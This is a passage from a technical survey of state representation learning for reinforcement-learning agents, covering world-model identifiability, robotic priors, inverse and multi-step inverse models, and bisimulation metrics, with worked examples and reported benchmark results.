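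Comparing different actions from the same state requires a simulator that can return to that state. A physical robot can't return to exactly the same state, so its designers have to rely on random variation in its actions, some of which will be worse than the policy's usual choice. As an agent becomes better and more consistent, its recent experience contains less evidence about what its other options would have led to, which makes its behaviour harder to explain.

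### What would have happened in the same event

Trying different actions shows the average outcome of each, but people who ask about a particular failure usually want to know what would have happened on that occasion if the agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat pushed off course by a hidden current. Before the boat sets out, a model can only predict its average position over all possible currents. After the trip, the question is where the boat would have ended up if it had taken another heading in the same current.

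The paper proves that, without further assumptions, ordinary experience cannot determine what would have happened under a different action, because nobody observes two actions under the same disturbance. In the one-dimensional example, the agent takes the action 0.5 at z = 1. The average outcome for that action is 0.7, but the actual outcome is 0.9, so the disturbance added 0.2. The average outcome for the action −0.5 is 0.3. Had the agent taken that action instead, the outcome would have been 0.5 if the disturbance also added 0.2, or 0.1 if it subtracted 0.2. Because the noise is symmetric, both possibilities produce the same distribution of outcomes for every action, so no experiment that tries one action at a time can distinguish them.

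If the disturbance simply adds to the effect of the action, the alternative outcome is the observed outcome plus the difference between the two predicted averages, here 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.5. The paper shows that this is a good approximation over short periods when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. In four simulated environments, the model explained 86–96% of the variation in the true alternative outcomes with this correction, compared with 38–46% without it. The correction can fail when objects collide, or when a worn motor delivers only part of each command, because the disturbance then changes the effect of the action.

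### Planning without named axes

Even when the theorem for controlled world models applies in full, it does not determine the rotation Q. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the rotated state still gives the same actions and the same cost as planning in the true one, provided that rotation does not change the cost. For example, suppose the gripper is 3 units from its target height and 4 units from its target opening, so its distance from the goal is 5. In the rotated coordinates, the differences are about 4.95 and −0.71, and the distance is still 5.

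Distance to a goal meets this condition, but a rule about one factor does not. "Keep the gripper below a certain height" is a limit on z₁, which in the learned state is (u + v)/√2. A designer has to know this combination to enforce the rule, and an analyst has to know it to explain an action in terms of the gripper's height. Even if the agent reaches every goal, neither u nor v has a meaning that a person could state in a few words.

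Finding the combination requires information from outside the training data, though possibly not much. If recovery is exact, two images with known height and opening are normally enough to work out Q in this example, and a state with 100 components would need about 100 such images. The agent's actions can also help, because they already have names. The predictor shows the direction in which the command "open the gripper" moves the learned state. If the designers know that this command changes only the gripper's opening, they can label that direction "opening".

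Other assumptions can remove the rotation. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that prediction with actions can identify each component individually, without assuming that the factors are normally distributed. Each factor would then have its own axis, but someone would still have to work out which factor each axis tracks.

### Recovering only what a task needs

Explaining a decision may not require every factor. For example, whether to brake for a pedestrian depends on the pedestrian's distance but not on the colour of a billboard. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026, ICML) examines when a model can separate the factors that matter for a task from the rest.

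If the learned state rotates distance and colour by 45 degrees, as in the gripper example, distance is (u + v)/√2. Braking then depends on both components, u and v, although it depends on only one true factor, distance. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a model without a further constraint links each task to at least as many components as there are relevant factors. They then add a sparsity penalty on the number of links between tasks and components. If the penalty brings the total number of links down to the true number or below, the components linked to a task depend only on the factors relevant to it. In the braking example, the model then has to give distance its own component.

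The theorem does not require linear dynamics, normally distributed factors or experiments that intervene on individual factors, but it identifies the relevant factors only as a group. If braking depends on both distance and speed, the two linked components may mix distance and speed in any reversible way, including nonlinear ways that the theorem for controlled world models would rule out. Someone explaining the agent's braking could then correctly say that the billboard played no part, but could not say which component stands for distance.

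The proof still assumes that observations are invertible, that the tasks are known or can be inferred, and that the effect of each factor on the task varies enough across situations. In simulations where a fifth of the factors were relevant, the selected components captured most of the information about those factors and little about the others. In a test with generated pictures of cats, changing the components for "wearing glasses" left other features mostly unchanged with the penalty, but also altered features such as colour without it. The researchers had to judge this by eye because the true factors behind such pictures are unknown. Neither test involved an agent learning from rewards.

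### How far real agents are from the assumptions

A single image of Pong is not an invertible observation, because it doesn't show velocity. Stacking images fixes this, but other hidden factors are harder to recover. In *Ada-Diffuser*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026) study a hidden factor that changes over time, such as the wind acting on a robot. They prove that four consecutive measurements, including one from the next step, are enough to identify the factor up to an invertible transformation, if different values of it lead to sufficiently different outcomes. This may be enough for control, because a policy can learn to undo the transformation. But the number learned for wind speed could be the cube of the speed, or a mixture of speed and direction.

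Linear dynamics and normal factors are also unrealistic for Pong, where the ball bounces and the edges of the screen limit every position. Klindt and colleagues prove that, in the class of worlds they study, normal factors are the only ones for which their kind of training always recovers the state up to a rotation. They tested how much normal factors matter on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a normal distribution, a linear function of the angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the learned state. When the angles came from a reinforcement-learning agent's recorded episodes, a linear function never explained more than 50%, and plans made in the learned state took longer routes.

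The recorded data broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment does not show which one mattered most. In the best of these runs, a linear probe still explained about 80% of the variation in each joint angle. An analyst who saw only the probe's results might think training had recovered the arm's true state, even though half of the variation in the learned state came from something else.

The requirement on actions is difficult in a different way. *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proves a version of the rotation result for a finite set of actions, which suits games like Pong better than continuous actions do. But the proof assumes that the agent chooses its actions independently of the state, which no agent that plays well does. Zhang and colleagues allow the action to depend on the state but assume that the distribution of states stays the same, whereas a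 learning agent keeps changing its policy and therefore the states it visits.

All these theorems also assume perfectly trained models and unlimited data. Klindt and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both prove that small training errors cause only small errors in the recovered state, but Zhang and colleagues' bound weakens as the representation margin shrinks. Calculating that margin requires the true dynamics, which are unknown for most real tasks.

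## Assumptions about time and physical motion

Some assumptions concern how the world changes over time. A robot's gripper can't jump across a table between consecutive camera images, so an encoder that places it in very different states in those images is probably representing something else.

In a 2013 review, Bengio, Courville and Vincent argued that successful representation learning depends on building in many general priors about the world. These include smoothness (similar inputs should lead to similar outputs), a hierarchy from simple features to abstract ones, and coherence over time. Such priors apply as well to a collection of videos as to a robot. In *Learning Robotic Perception Through Prior Knowledge* (2018), Jonschkowski objects that they describe the world as a passive observer without goals would see it. A robot also has access to its own actions and the rewards that followed,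 and the laws of physics limit what its actions can change.

### Five priors for robots

In *State Representation Learning in Robotics*, Jonschkowski and Brock (2014) proposed five "robotic priors". The first, simplicity, is that only a few properties of the world matter for a given task. The designer applies it by giving the learned state few components, not by adding a loss. The other four are losses that the encoder minimises. In the formulas, which follow Jonschkowski's thesis, s_t is the learned state at time t, Δs_t = s_{t+1} − s_t is its change over the next step, and E is an average over the robot's experience.

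Temporal coherence assumes that relevant properties change gradually. It corresponds to Newton's first law, since objects have inertia:

L_coherence = E[‖Δs_t‖²]

Proportionality assumes that an action changes the state by the same amount each time. This follows Newton's second law, by which the same force gives the same mass the same acceleration. The average covers pairs of times t₁ and t₂ at which the robot took the same action:

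L_proportionality = E[(‖Δs_t₂‖ − ‖Δs_t₁‖)²]

Causality assumes that the state and the action together determine the reward. If the same action earned different rewards at two times, the situations must have differed, so the encoder should place them far apart. The average covers only such pairs:

L_causality = E[exp(−‖s_t₂ − s_t₁‖²)]

Repeatability assumes that the state and the action also determine the next state. The same action in similar states should therefore change the state in the same direction and by the same amount:

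L_repeatability = E[exp(−‖s_t₂ − s_t₁‖²) × ‖Δs_t₂ − Δs_t₁‖²]

Here the average again covers all pairs with the same action. Jonschkowski relates causality and repeatability to Newton's third law, but determinism, which he also mentions, describes them better.

Each prior has exceptions. A robot that drives into a wall stays where it is, which breaks proportionality, and a noisy motor breaks repeatability. Training minimises a weighted sum of the four losses, so the encoder can tolerate exceptions if the priors hold most of the time.

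### A robot on a line

Suppose a robot takes the same action three times, stepping right from position 0 to positions 1, 2 and 3, and receives a reward of 1 only on reaching position 3. The table gives the losses, weighted equally, for four possible encoders.

| Learned states for positions 0 to 3 | Coherence | Proportionality | Causality | Repeatability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
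| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 1.19 |
| 0, 0.7, 1.4, 2.1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 1.82 |

The first encoder ignores its input and always outputs the same state. It satisfies three of the priors, because a state that never changes is smooth, proportional and repeatable. Only the causality loss penalises it. Without a term that pushes states apart, this useless encoder would achieve the lowest possible loss.

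The second encoder reproduces the true positions. Its causality loss compares the state before the rewarded step, 2, with the states before the other two steps, 0 and 1. This loss is the average of exp(−4) and exp(−1), which is 0.19. Each step has length 1, so the coherence loss is 1 and the total is 1.19, higher than the constant encoder's. Scaling the positions by 0.7 reduces the total to 0.87, which is below the constant encoder's. The lowest total for evenly spaced positions is 0.82, with steps of about 0.54.

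The outcome also depends on the weights. If causality counts double, the constant encoder scores 2 and the true line scores 1.39. If coherence counts more than 2.5 times as much as causality, the constant encoder scores better than every evenly spaced line.

The fourth encoder separates only the positions that differ in immediate reward. Stepping right earns nothing from either position 0 or position 1, so the causality loss does not separate them. On coherence and causality alone, this encoder scores 0.70, better than any evenly spaced line. The other two losses rule it out because the same action moves the state from position 1 but not from position 0. Jonschkowski describes the same effect in his experiments, where the causality loss separates situations with different immediate rewards and the repeatability loss extends this separation to the situations that lead to them.

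The world models in the previous section avoid the constant encoder without using rewards, because their learned state must have a variance of 1 in every direction.

The four losses depend only on distances and on differences between state changes, so, as with those models, rotating or reflecting the learned state does not change them. On the line, for example, 3, 2, 1, 0 gives the same losses as 0, 1, 2, 3.

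### Rooms and racetracks

Jonschkowski tested the priors on a simulated robot in a square room with walls of different colours. The robot received a reward of 10 for being near one corner and a penalty of 1 for touching a wall. It performed 5,000 random actions, from which a linear encoder learned to turn each 16-by-16-pixel image into two numbers. When he plotted the learned states, they formed a square that matched the room. This happened both with a camera on the robot and with one looking down from above, although the two views look almost nothing alike.

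Adding moving distractors (three circles on the floor and four rectangles along the walls) did not change the learned state. But these distractors differed from their background only in the red channel, so the encoder could remove them by ignoring that channel, and real distractors are rarely so easy to remove.

A second task involved two toy cars on a track. The robot controlled the red car's speed and received more reward for going faster, unless the car flew off in a sharp bend. The green car moved at random and had no effect on the reward. When the learned state had two components, the states formed a circle that matched the red car's position on the track. When it had five, the state also contained the green car's position, but varied less with it than with the red car's.

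The green car appeared in the learned state because of the causality loss. The same speed at nearly the same place sometimes threw the red car off the track and sometimes did not, partly because of random variation in the motor. The loss favours any feature that distinguishes the two outcomes, and in a limited sample the green car's position helped. An analyst who saw the green car in the state might conclude that it matters to the task, when it only helped to fit noise in the rewards.

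The learned state also made the task easier to learn. In a harder version of the room, where the robot could turn, a policy using five learned components received a reward of about 430 per episode and reached the goal in about 7 steps. A policy given the robot's true position and orientation needed about one step fewer. With raw pixels, the robot usually spun on the spot or did not move. The comparison puts raw pixels at some disadvantage, because the learning algorithm generalised according to the distance between inputs. Distances between images are a poor guide to where the robot is, whereas a deep network can learn a better measure of similarity.

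The encoder also worked for three new tasks in the same room, such as reaching the opposite corner. The robot learned these tasks about as quickly with this encoder as with encoders trained specifically for them. All three tasks depended on the robot's position and orientation, so the result shows that the state representation was useful for more than one goal, but not that it would work in another room.

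Jonschkowski later divided the state into positions and velocities and added priors for each part: positions of relevant objects should vary, speeds should change slowly, and things the robot can control are probably relevant. A person therefore knows in advance which components are meant to describe motion, but not which object each one describes.

### Backgrounds that change between episodes

Lesort, Seurin and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised state representation learning with robotic priors*, tested the losses on larger images with a deep network. The main task was to learn the 3D position of a simulated robot's hand as it reached for a button. To score an encoder, they took each image, found the images with the most similar learned states, and measured the average squared distance between the true positions. Lower scores are better, and they are comparable only within a row.

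| What changed in the images | Trained on true positions | Four priors | Four priors and a reference point | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a mobile robot in a room | 0.185 | 0.253 | 0.217 | 1.7 |
| Small objects that moved during an episode | 0.030 | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.099 |
| The robot's other arm, in a new place each episode | 0.071 | 0.280 | 0.078 | 0.148 |
| The colour of every object, each episode | 0.040 | not reported | 0.196 | 0.267 |

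An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct images, so it tends to keep whatever takes up many pixels. The four priors did better than the autoencoder when the distractors moved during an episode, but worse when the distractor was an arm that stayed still within each episode and changed position between episodes. In that case, the states learned with the priors fell into 26 clusters, one for each episode. Two images with the hand in the same place had different states if they came from different episodes.

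Lesort and colleagues point out that none of the priors brings states from different episodes together. The causality loss can even push them apart. Suppose the line robot makes the same journey twice, once in a red room and once in a blue one. If both journeys use the states 0, 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1, the total loss is 0.87, as before. If the encoder moves the blue journey's states far from the red ones, half of the pairs that the causality loss compares lie in different rooms and contribute almost nothing. The causality loss then falls from 0.38 to 0.19 and the total to 0.68, so the encoder gets a better score for recording the colour of the room.

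The temporal coherence prior helps to remove distractors that change quickly and at random, but not those that change only between episodes, such as the colour of a wall, because these are temporally coherent too.

The remedy was a fifth loss. The robot receives a signal whenever it reaches a particular reference point, and the encoder must give all these moments similar states:

L_reference = E[‖s_t₂ − s_t₁‖²], over pairs of times at the reference point

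With a reference point near the button, the score for the arm task improved from 0.280 to 0.078, close to that of an encoder trained on the true positions. When every object changed colour between episodes, the fifth loss was not enough. The score was 0.196 with the button as the reference point and 0.230 with the hand's starting position, compared with 0.040 for training on true positions. The reference signal also weakens the claim that the method needs no labels, because someone has to tell the robot when it has returned to the same place.

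*State Representation Learning with Robotic Priors for Partially Observable Environments* (Morik, Rastogi and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to several landmarks and used a recurrent encoder to deal with partial observability.

### From matching actions to rewards and continuous movement

The original losses compare moments when the robot took the same action. Such moments are easy to find with four or 25 possible actions, but a robot that can choose any speed and turning rate almost never takes exactly the same action twice.

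Botteghi, Obbink and colleagues (2020), in *Low Dimensional State Representation Learning with Reward-shaped Priors*, selected pairs of steps by reward instead of by action. Their proportionality and repeatability losses cover pairs with similar changes in reward, and their causality loss covers all pairs with different rewards. They tested the method on a wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner that measures distances. The robot had to reach a target, and its reward depended on its distance from the target. With the new priors, the robot crashed less often during training than with the original ones. Its policy improved almost as fast as one given the robot's true position, while a policy trained on raw sensor data had not converged after 1,200 episodes.

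This change makes the proportionality loss less faithful to physics. A robot that turns on the spot and one that circles the target both stay at a constant distance from it, so neither robot's reward changes. The new loss therefore favours equal state changes for both, although only one robot changes position. The choice of reward also affected the learned states. When the reward depended on distance, the states grouped clearly by distance but less clearly by the robot's orientation.

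Botteghi and colleagues gave the state ten components, but in four of the five simulated environments it varied in only four independent directions. In the other environment, where an obstacle blocked the route, it varied in five, and they interpret the extra direction as information about the obstacle. The first direction had a correlation of 0.86 with the robot's horizontal position. The second correlated with vertical position (0.68), orientation (0.70) and distance to the target (0.80), so it can't be labelled as any one of them. The fourth had no correlation above 0.19 with any of these quantities.

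They also transferred the policy to a real robot and switched off the lights during some runs. The robot turned around in the dark without hitting anything and drove to the target when the lights came back on. They took this as evidence of robust skills, but the laser scanner works in the dark, so the robot could still detect obstacles even if the part of its state that came from the camera was useless.

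Botteghi, Alaa and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional State Representation Learning with Robotics Priors in Continuous Action Spaces*, returned to actions but replaced exact matches with degrees of similarity. Each pair of steps now counts in proportion to

exp(−β‖a_t₁ − a_t₂‖²)

which is 1 for identical actions and close to 0 for very different ones. The coherence loss also allows larger state changes after larger actions:

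L_coherence = E[(‖Δs_t‖ × exp(−α‖a_t‖))²]

With α = 0.5, for example, a state change of 2 after an action of size 2 gets a penalty of 0.54 instead of 4. This is closer to how a robot moves, since a faster robot travels further between two images.

In three simulated environments, policies that used these states reached their targets without a collision more often than policies that used the original priors, the reward-shaped priors or an autoencoder. The learned states also formed a smoother plot than those from the reward-shaped priors, which had breaks near obstacles, where the reward changes suddenly. The policy worked on a real robot without further training, including when the lighting changed and when a moving object was in its path, but the evidence is a video rather than a count of successes.

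The 2021 version of the causality loss no longer uses rewards. It pushes apart all pairs of states in which the robot took similar actions, which rules out a constant encoder but provides no information about what matters for the task. The name "causality" therefore refers to different assumptions in the three versions.

### Learning the state separately or end to end

All these methods train the encoder with losses other than the policy's own, whereas end-to-end learning trains the encoder and policy together to earn more reward. Lesort and colleagues argue in their 2018 overview that separate training makes the policy's problem smaller, requires less experience, which is expensive to collect on a real robot, and allows several tasks to share one state. Keeping the encoder fixed while the policy learns also prevents feature names from going out of date.

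The risk is that the encoder, trained before the policy, discards information the policy needs. *S-RL Toolbox* (Raffin, Hill and colleagues, 2018), which provides robot tasks and measures for comparing encoders, reports that autoencoders fail to reconstruct objects that are too small, even if the task depends on them. An end-to-end agent at least receives a signal when it misses such an object, because it earns less reward.

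In 2020, Botteghi and colleagues compromised by retraining their robot's encoder at intervals during policy learning. They warn that more frequent updates make learning unstable, and that rewards may drop after each update because the policy's input suddenly changes.

Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling feature extraction from policy learning*, compared the two approaches on tasks in which a robot had to reach a target that moved to a new place each episode. A good state had to include both the robot's position and the target's. An inverse model, which predicts the robot's action from two successive states, captures the robot but not the target, since the robot's movements don't affect the target. Reconstructing the image and predicting the reward can capture the target. The simplest way to use all three is to add up their losses and apply the sum to one shared state:

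L = w₁ L_reconstruction + w₂ L_reward + w₃ L_inverse

But the losses may compete for the same components, so the researchers split the state into two parts. For the wheeled robots, reconstruction and reward prediction trained 198 components, and the inverse model trained the other 2. The policy received all 200. The encoders learned from 20,000 steps of random behaviour, and the policies then trained with PPO. The table shows the average reward at the end of training, out of a maximum of 250 for the wheeled robots and 5 for the arm.

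| What the policy received | Wheeled robot | Robot arm | Three-wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 234.4 | 4.2 | 243.7 |
| Raw pixels (end to end) | 231.5 | 2.6 | 185.2 |
| Split state | 232.1 | 3.7 | 237.8 |
| Same losses on one shared state | 183.6 | 2.9 | 216.8 |
| Autoencoder | 192.6 | 3.4 | 230.3 |
| Untrained random encoder | 208.0 | 4.1 | 201.5 |
| Four robotic priors | 6.2 | 2.6 | −1.1 |

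On the wheeled robot, agents using the split state and agents using raw pixels ended up with about equal reward, but those using the split state reached that level sooner. After a million steps, their reward was 205.5, compared with 136.3 for agents using pixels. On the other two tasks, agents using the split state were still ahead at the end of training. Separate learning therefore mostly reduced the experience needed on the first task. It is unknown how much it would have improved the final policy on the other two with more training.

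Comparing the split and shared states is more informative, because both are trained with the same three losses. On the three-wheeled robot, the researchers measured how strongly each true coordinate correlated with its best-matching state component. For the robot's own position, the correlations were at least 0.95 in both states. For the target's position, they were 0.61 and 0.73 in the split state but 0.22 and 0.20 in the shared one. Splitting the state also makes it easier to interpret, since an analyst knows in advance which two components should contain the robot's position.

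The choice of loss weights still mattered after the split, because both parts shared most of the encoder. On the wheeled robot, equal weights gave a reward of 225.2, but weighting reconstruction ten times as heavily as the other losses reduced it to 176.5.

The random encoder complicates the case for learned states. On the arm task, a policy using its untrained features did almost as well as one that received the true positions, and better than one using the split state. Raffin and colleagues suggest that in visually simple scenes, random features preserve enough information for the policy to use. A high reward in such tasks is therefore weak evidence that training has taught the encoder anything about the world.

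The robotic priors failed on both wheeled robots for the same reason as in the 2017 benchmark. The target stayed still within an episode and moved between episodes, so the encoder produced one cluster per episode. Yet *S-RL Toolbox* reports that, on the wheeled robot with a changing target, these priors had the lowest, and so best, nearest-neighbour score of any learned state, at 0.090 compared with 0.130 for the next best. This is probably because a state's nearest neighbours came from the same episode and so had the same target. The score measures whether nearby states are truly similar, so it can fail to detect that similar situations from different episodes lie far apart.

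Separate learning also depends on the experience the encoder learns from. Merckling, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues (2022), in *Exploratory State Representation Learning*, note that random behaviour often misses large parts of an environment. In their U-shaped maze, a robot moving at random almost never reached the other end within 500 steps. They trained an encoder to predict the next image, together with exploration policies that earned an internal reward for finding transitions the models had not yet learned. These policies reached the end of the maze almost twice as fast as policies that tried to act as unpredictably as possible.

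The researchers then fixed the encoder and trained new policies on three tasks: reaching goals in the maze, swinging up a pendulum and making a simulated two-legged robot run. Their state was the only learned one that worked on all three. An autoencoder trained on equally varied experience did about as well on the pendulum and the running robot but failed in the maze, where a single image may not show where the robot is. A random encoder failed on every task, unlike in the simpler scenes of the 2019 experiments. The researchers didn't have enough computing power to include recent end-to-end methods. The results therefore support their way of learning a state separately, but they don't show that separate learning is better than end-to-end learning.

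In one test, a wall of the maze changed colour at random after every step. The encoder predicted a neutral grey for the wall, and the robot reached its goals as often as before. If the wall had kept its colour throughout an episode, its colour would have been predictable from the previous image, so the same training could have led the encoder to store it. Merckling and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering can remove information a later task needs. If the robot had to respond to a coloured signal it could neither control nor predict, the encoder might discard the signal before the policy began to learn.

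## Assumptions about actions and reward

A camera above a robot's workbench might record the gripper, a box the gripper can push, a painted mark where the box should go, a wall clock and a television. The robotic priors in the previous section describe how such things move. Other losses specify more directly which of them belong in the learned state: those the robot can influence, those that affect its reward, or those that help predict the next learned state.

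### What the agent can influence

An inverse model works out which action the agent took from the learned states before and after it. With φ as the encoder and h as the inverse model, the loss is

L_inverse = E[‖h(φ(o_t), φ(o_{t+1})) − a_t‖²]

Training adjusts the encoder along with the inverse model, so the learned state comes to contain whatever reveals the action, which includes the gripper's position but not the picture on the television.

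In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) combined this loss with prediction of the next learned state and tested it on images of a triangle that moved and turned. When the actions controlled both position and rotation, a decoder trained afterwards could redraw the triangle sharply from the learned state. When the triangle turned at random instead, the decoder drew a blur because the state did not contain the orientation. The learned state depended on what the agent could do, not just on what was in the images.

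The loss works less well for objects the agent moves only indirectly. In Push-T, a task where the agent pushes a block across a surface, the pusher's own movement usually reveals the action. A linear probe explained 99% of the variation in the pusher's position but only 66% in the block's orientation, although the task depends on both. An encoder trained without an inverse model reached 93% for the orientation.

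A one-step inverse model can also merge situations that the agent needs to tell apart. Suppose a cart runs on a circular track with six stops, numbered 1 to 6, and can move back one stop, stay or move forward one stop. An encoder could give stops 1 and 4 the code A, stops 2 and 5 the code B, and stops 3 and 6 the code C. A change from A to B then always means "forward", a change from A to C always means "back", and no change means "stay". The inverse model makes no errors, so separating the stops that share a code wouldn't lower its loss. Training the encoder to predict the next code as well doesn't help, because the current code and the action already determine it. But an agent told to drive the cart from stop 1 to stop 4 couldn't tell from the code whether it had arrived, because both stops have the code A.

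### Looking several steps ahead

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, predict the first action on the way to a state k steps later:

L_multi-step = −log P(a_t | φ(o_t), φ(o_{t+k}), k)

Training draws k at random between 1 and a maximum K. With k = 2, a cart that starts at stop 1 and ends at stop 2 must have first stayed or moved forward, while one that ends at stop 5 must have first moved back. The merged encoder cannot tell these cases apart because stops 2 and 5 share the code B, so separating the stops lowers the loss.

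The method also limits the number of codes, since an encoder that copied the whole image would predict actions just as well. Lamb and colleagues give a proof that the smallest encoder with the lowest possible loss recovers exactly the part of the world that the agent controls. They assume that

- this part has finitely many states and changes deterministically,
- the agent can get from any state to any other within D steps,
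- each observation reveals the full state, and
- the agent tries every action everywhere, and its choices don't depend on anything outside its control.

The last assumption holds for random behaviour but not for a trained policy that reacts to a distractor.

A test of the multi-step method used a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, with a television, flashing lights and nodding toy birds nearby as distractors. The method learned its states from six hours of random movement, and a probe could identify the arm's position from those states 99.83% of the time. Accuracy was 86.75% for a one-step inverse model, which merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicted. It was 21% for an autoencoder, whose states also recorded the distractors.

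*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) corrects a mistake in the proof. The proof relied on a horizon of K = D being enough, but in some worlds the encoder needs a longer one. Whenever some finite horizon is enough, K = 2D² + D is too. This is 21 when D = 3, for example, although a smaller K may be enough.

In some periodic worlds, no horizon is enough to separate all the states. If the cart can't stay where it is, it alternates between odd and even stops. k then determines whether the cart ends on an odd or an even stop, so the codes A, B and C are enough to predict the first action of a randomly moving cart at any horizon. Lamb and colleagues give this version of the example, and their method does not separate the stops in it.

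Levine and colleagues add a second loss, which trains the encoder so that the current code and action determine the next code. They prove that the two losses together recover a correct controllable state even when the world's dynamics are periodic. In a maze built to be periodic, 19 of 20 training runs with both losses produced an encoder good enough for planning, compared with 1 of 20 for the original method. In an ordinary maze, both methods succeeded every time. Levine and colleagues describe the original method's failures as edge cases, because K = D works if there is even one state in which the agent can stay put.

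On the track without a stay action, even the corrected method leaves stops 1 and 4 merged. This is correct by the method's definition, because the cart doesn't control the alternation between odd and even, which continues whatever the cart does. But if stop 4 has a reward and stop 1 doesn't, the cart's representation needs to distinguish them. The painted mark on the workbench raises the same problem, because the robot cannot move the mark but its representation has to include the mark's location.

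### Giving each action its own direction

Inverse models determine which information the state contains, but not how that information is arranged. Two older proposals also use actions to determine what each component represents.

*Independently Controllable Factors* (Thomas, Pondard and colleagues, 2017) pairs each component of the state with its own policy, which should change that component and leave the others alone. The training objective rewards selectivity, the component's share of the total change:

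selectivity of component k = |change in component k| / (sum of the absolute changes in all components)

An encoder might mix the height and opening of the gripper described earlier into two components, u and v. When height and opening are separate components, opening the gripper by one unit changes opening by 1 and height by 0, so the selectivity is 1. When they are mixed, the same action changes u by 0.71 and v by −0.71, so the selectivity is 0.5. The objective therefore favours the components that people have words for. It can't separate things that always move together, such as the gripper and an object it is holding.

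François-Lavet, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations*, let the designer choose the directions. For each action a, the designer supplies a vector v(a), and an "interpretability loss" aligns the predicted change in the state with it:

L_interpretability = −cos(predicted change in the chosen components, v(a))

If the designer assigns the direction (1, 0) to "open the gripper", a predicted change of (0.71, −0.71) has a loss of −0.71, while a change of (1, 0) has the minimum loss of −1. This assignment gives the first component a meaning before training starts. But the designer must know what each action does, and can use the loss to label only features that an action changes directly, which excludes the painted mark. It is also hard to decide which direction to assign when the action is a language model's choice of its next word.

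### What affects reward

A second approach measures how different two situations are by their consequences for reward. The bisimulation distance between states s and s′ is

d(s, s′) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)) ]

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The definition of d therefore uses d itself, but calculating it repeatedly converges to a single answer. Two states are at distance 0 exactly when a model abstraction, the strictest type on the ladder of abstractions, could merge them. For example, two images of the workbench that differ only in the time on the clock are at distance 0.

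In the loop of four states from the earlier section, states 1 and 3 give a reward of 1, states 2 and 4 give none, and γ is 0.9. The distance between states 1 and 3 is 0. For states 1 and 2, the rewards differ by 1 whatever the action, and taking the same action in both always leads to another pair in which only one state gives a reward. Their distance d therefore satisfies d = 1 + 0.9d, so d = 10.

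The distance between two states is never smaller than the difference between their optimal values, so states that are close together have similar values. Here the optimal values are 10 and 9, and the distance is ten times the difference between them. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the metric as overly pessimistic because it considers the worst case over all actions. A later version of the metric compares only what the agent's current policy would do. Under the best policy, the agent stays in state 1 and moves from state 2 to a state that gives reward, so the distance is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, which equals the difference in value.

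However, the policy-based distance can depend on irrelevant details. Suppose two actions are equally good and the policy chooses between them according to the clock. The two actions lead to different states, so the distance between two situations that differ only in the time is no longer 0, and training pushes the encoder to store the time. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows that this distance is guaranteed to ignore distractors only if the policy ignores them, and that even an optimal policy may not.

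Deep agents learn an encoder whose distances approximate d. For a pair of observations, the loss is

L_metric = (‖φ(o_i) − φ(o_j)‖ − d̂(o_i, o_j))²

where d̂ combines the difference in the sampled rewards with an estimate of the distance between the next learned states. Deep bisimulation for control (DBC), which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues introduced in 2021, predicts the next learned state as a bell curve, because the distance between two bell curves has a simple formula. MICo, by Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), avoids this assumption by sampling one next state for each observation and comparing the samples. The price is that a state can have a positive distance from itself. If it leads to either of two states with equal probability, and these are at distance 1 from each other, two independent samples differ half the time. With γ = 0.9, the state's distance from itself is then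 at least 0.45.

All these distances are computed from rewards, so they are uninformative until the agent finds some. If every reward so far has been 0, the estimated distances can all be 0 too, and a constant encoder fits them perfectly. Echchahed and Castro describe such collapses as a known weakness when rewards are sparse, along with the opposite problem, distances that grow without limit. One remedy limits the size of the learned state, gives the agent an extra reward for exploring, and adds an inverse model so that the state represents something before the agent finds any reward.

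A change of task causes a different problem, because the encoder may have discarded information that the new task requires. In the loop, the encoder merges states 1 and 3 because both give reward. If state 3 later stops giving reward, the agent needs to tell the two states apart, but their representations are the same.

### What predicts the next learned state

The third approach asks only that the learned state predict its own successor. With F as the predictor, the self-prediction loss is

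L_prediction = E[‖F(φ(o_t), a_t) − φ(o_{t+1})‖²]

A constant encoder makes this loss 0, so every method needs something to prevent collapse.

Contrastive learning does so by comparison. The predictor must pick out the true next state from N candidates, most of them taken from other moments:

L_contrastive = −log [ exp(sim(ẑ, z_{t+1})) / Σ_j exp(sim(ẑ, z_j)) ]

Here ẑ is the predicted state, sim measures similarity and the sum covers all N candidates. A constant encoder gives every candidate the same state, so the loss is log N, or 4.6 for 100 candidates. But any detail that helps to tell the candidates apart lowers the loss, including the time on the clock. Lamb and colleagues give the example of a divided motorway, where a contrastive encoder learns a different state for every arrangement of cars on the opposite carriageway, even though those cars can never affect the driver.

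Other methods train the encoder to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. This works in practice, but nobody fully understands why. A third option is to use a fixed encoder that was trained on other images.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler remedy, the bell-curve penalty described earlier for stabilising value learning. The penalty requires equal variance in every direction, which rules out a constant encoder.

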